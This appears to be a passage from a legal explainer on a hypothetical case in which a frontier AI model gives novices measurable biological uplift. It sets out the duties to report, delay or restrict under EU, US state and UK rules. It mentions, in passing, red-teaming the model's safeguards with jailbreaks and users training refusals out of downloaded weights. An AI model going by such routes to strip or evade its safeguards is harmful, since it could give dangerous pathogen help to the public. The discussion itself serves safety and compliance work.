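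None of the reporting dates in the table depends on the finding itself. The company should have sent the Article 52 notice before the trial. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold of 10^25 operations, but this model is more than ten times over it. The framework was probably also due in 2026, because the four weeks allowed after the notice would already have passed. The company could still have to reassess the framework if the trial's result gives reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate.

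If the company uses the full extension for its Model Report, the AI Office might not see the trial data until three weeks after the public gets the model. The state agencies might wait until the end of March. The company can and should send the result to all of them in January.

### Whether the danger is imminent

The 24-hour rule doesn't apply when a scientist sees novices triple their success rate, even on the day before launch, because there has been no critical safety incident.

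Because its staff have been using the model, the company should search their logs for attempts to get help with a pathogen. If it found that an employee was planning an attack, it should call the police at once, whatever the AI laws require. In the UK, terrorism law could make that call compulsory. If someone had already fallen ill, the company would also have to work out whether the US state and EU deadlines for reporting incidents had started.

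### Whether the result belongs in the internal-use summary

On a narrow reading, the company could leave out a trial of what the public might do. But most of its engineers are presumably novices in virology, and any who can use the version without refusals could get the same help as the volunteers. The company should therefore assess that risk and include the result.

It also needn't wait for March, because none of the three laws prevents a company from sending a summary early.

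Meanwhile, the company must judge whether the risk is acceptable under the Code if staff keep using the model. That judgement would be easier to defend if the company gave only a few named researchers access to the version without refusals and recorded what they ask it.

### Whether to delay the release

No American or British statute requires the company to delay the launch because of this result. The Code requires the company to keep the model off the EU market if the risk is unacceptable, and the company's own framework may contain a similar promise that California and New York can enforce.

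A bigger trial would not settle the matter by 22 February. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side of the estimate would take roughly 310 participants, five times as many as before. The capability is already fairly clear, so the company would do better to spend the six weeks testing the safeguards. It could have biologists and experienced attackers try to get the same help from the version that customers will use.

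If they fail after a serious effort, the company could launch on time and limit detailed virology help to vetted laboratories. The Code lists this kind of staged access as an example of a mitigation. If they succeed with ordinary jailbreaks, the company should delay the launch. It could later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that would not undo help someone had already received.

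If the company launched in the US first, the EU could still learn the result, because the company would have to publish its US transparency report at launch. The public version can give the success rates without naming the laboratory procedure. Illinois also requires the summary to be machine-readable, according to the Illinois General Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state's framework duty starts only in 2028, so a company might argue that until then it has no framework assessments to summarise for Illinois. It would gain little from this argument, because California and New York already require the same assessments.

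Delaying the launch worldwide would also delay the transparency report and the Model Report. If the company moved the launch to June, the internal-use summary would be the only compulsory document likely to mention the finding before then. A company that delays for safety reasons should therefore tell CAISI, AISI and the AI Office why.

### If the model is already public

The company would have no launch to delay and would owe no new transparency report in the American states until it released a substantially modified version. In the EU, it would have to update its Model Report if the result materially undermined its case for accepting the risk.

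Government powers would be easier to use. The Commission could evaluate the model and request its withdrawal without a dispute over whether the Act applies to testing. UK ministers would have a better argument that an emergency already existed. BIS could act as it did in June 2026, although the same legal doubts would remain.

The company would also have to review what it had told the public. If its system card reported no biological uplift, that may have been honest at the time, but repeating it to a customer after 11 January would be hard to defend as good faith.

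### If anyone can download the weights

If the model's weights were downloadable, the result of testing it without refusals would matter far more, because users can often train refusals away. The company could take down its own copy, and the Commission could request this, but downloaded copies would remain. The export rules would help little, since they generally exclude software and technology that have already been published.

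The reporting duties would not pass to the model's new users either. Someone who downloaded it and removed its refusals would probably not be a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person has used or intends to use. The original company would still have to assess the risk under the EU Code, although its duty to protect the weights from theft would end once they were public.

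If the company had only planned to publish the weights on 22 February, it should cancel that plan and release the model in stages through its own servers.

### If the company is below the revenue line

If the company's revenue were, say, $400 million, it would still be a frontier developer and would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to produce a framework, internal-use summary or disclosure statement, and its transparency report could leave out the risk assessment. State law would then not require the company to tell officials about the finding.

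The company should check the figure again each January, when the test moves to a new year's revenue, because a fast-growing developer could have gone from small to large on 1 January 2027.

The EU duties have no such revenue threshold. The Code lets small and some medium-sized companies give less detail in a Model Report, but a company with $400 million in revenue is probably too big to qualify. SB 53 would still protect the company's safety staff from retaliation, but it would not require the company to run the anonymous internal channel.

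### If an outside evaluator made the finding

An evaluator that ran the same trial would not have to report to any of the three governments. Once the company learned the result, it would have the same duties as if it had run the trial itself. The evaluator should therefore keep proof of when it sent the result.

For models already on the market, the Code gives some evaluators more protection than a typical NDA. Signatories must offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. They also promise not to retaliate against an evaluator for publishing findings if the evaluator follows certain rules. The company's disclosure procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. If it learned of them on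 11 January, that period would end on 22 February.

The company could ask for more time if publication would materially increase the risk, which is plausible for a biological result. These promises cover monitoring after release, so an evaluator testing an unreleased model would still depend mainly on its contract.

### If the company will never offer the model in the EU

The Article 52 notice and the Model Report would normally no longer be needed, but the duties under US state law and the UK's voluntary arrangements would not change.

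"Never" has to be true in practice, so the company would need to clearly exclude the EU in its terms and keep the model out of any EU offices it has.

### Common mistakes

The company's most likely mistake is to treat the finding as a California incident, with a deadline of 26 January, 15 days after the trial. Its lawyers would then correctly conclude that no incident had occurred, and the company would take no further action. But the requirements for the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summary and the Model Report apply even without an incident.

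Companies may also wrongly assume that they need not report what one government already knows. Even if AISI had run the trial, the company would still have to send California its summary and the AI Office its Model Report. Informal testing by CAISI does not count as a federal standard that can replace state incident reporting. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires even a developer that uses such a standard to send New York copies of its incident reports at the same time.

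In Europe, a company might send its Model Report to the national regulator it usually deals with instead of the AI Office.

None of the recipients in the table approves models for release, so treating a filing as clearance is another error. If officials had not replied by 22 February, that would not mean they had accepted the risk.

Finally, a company that fixes the problem should still keep its records of the trial, even if they are embarrassing. The Code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. The company should keep the raw data too, because a regulator who doubts the fix will want to compare the model before and after it.
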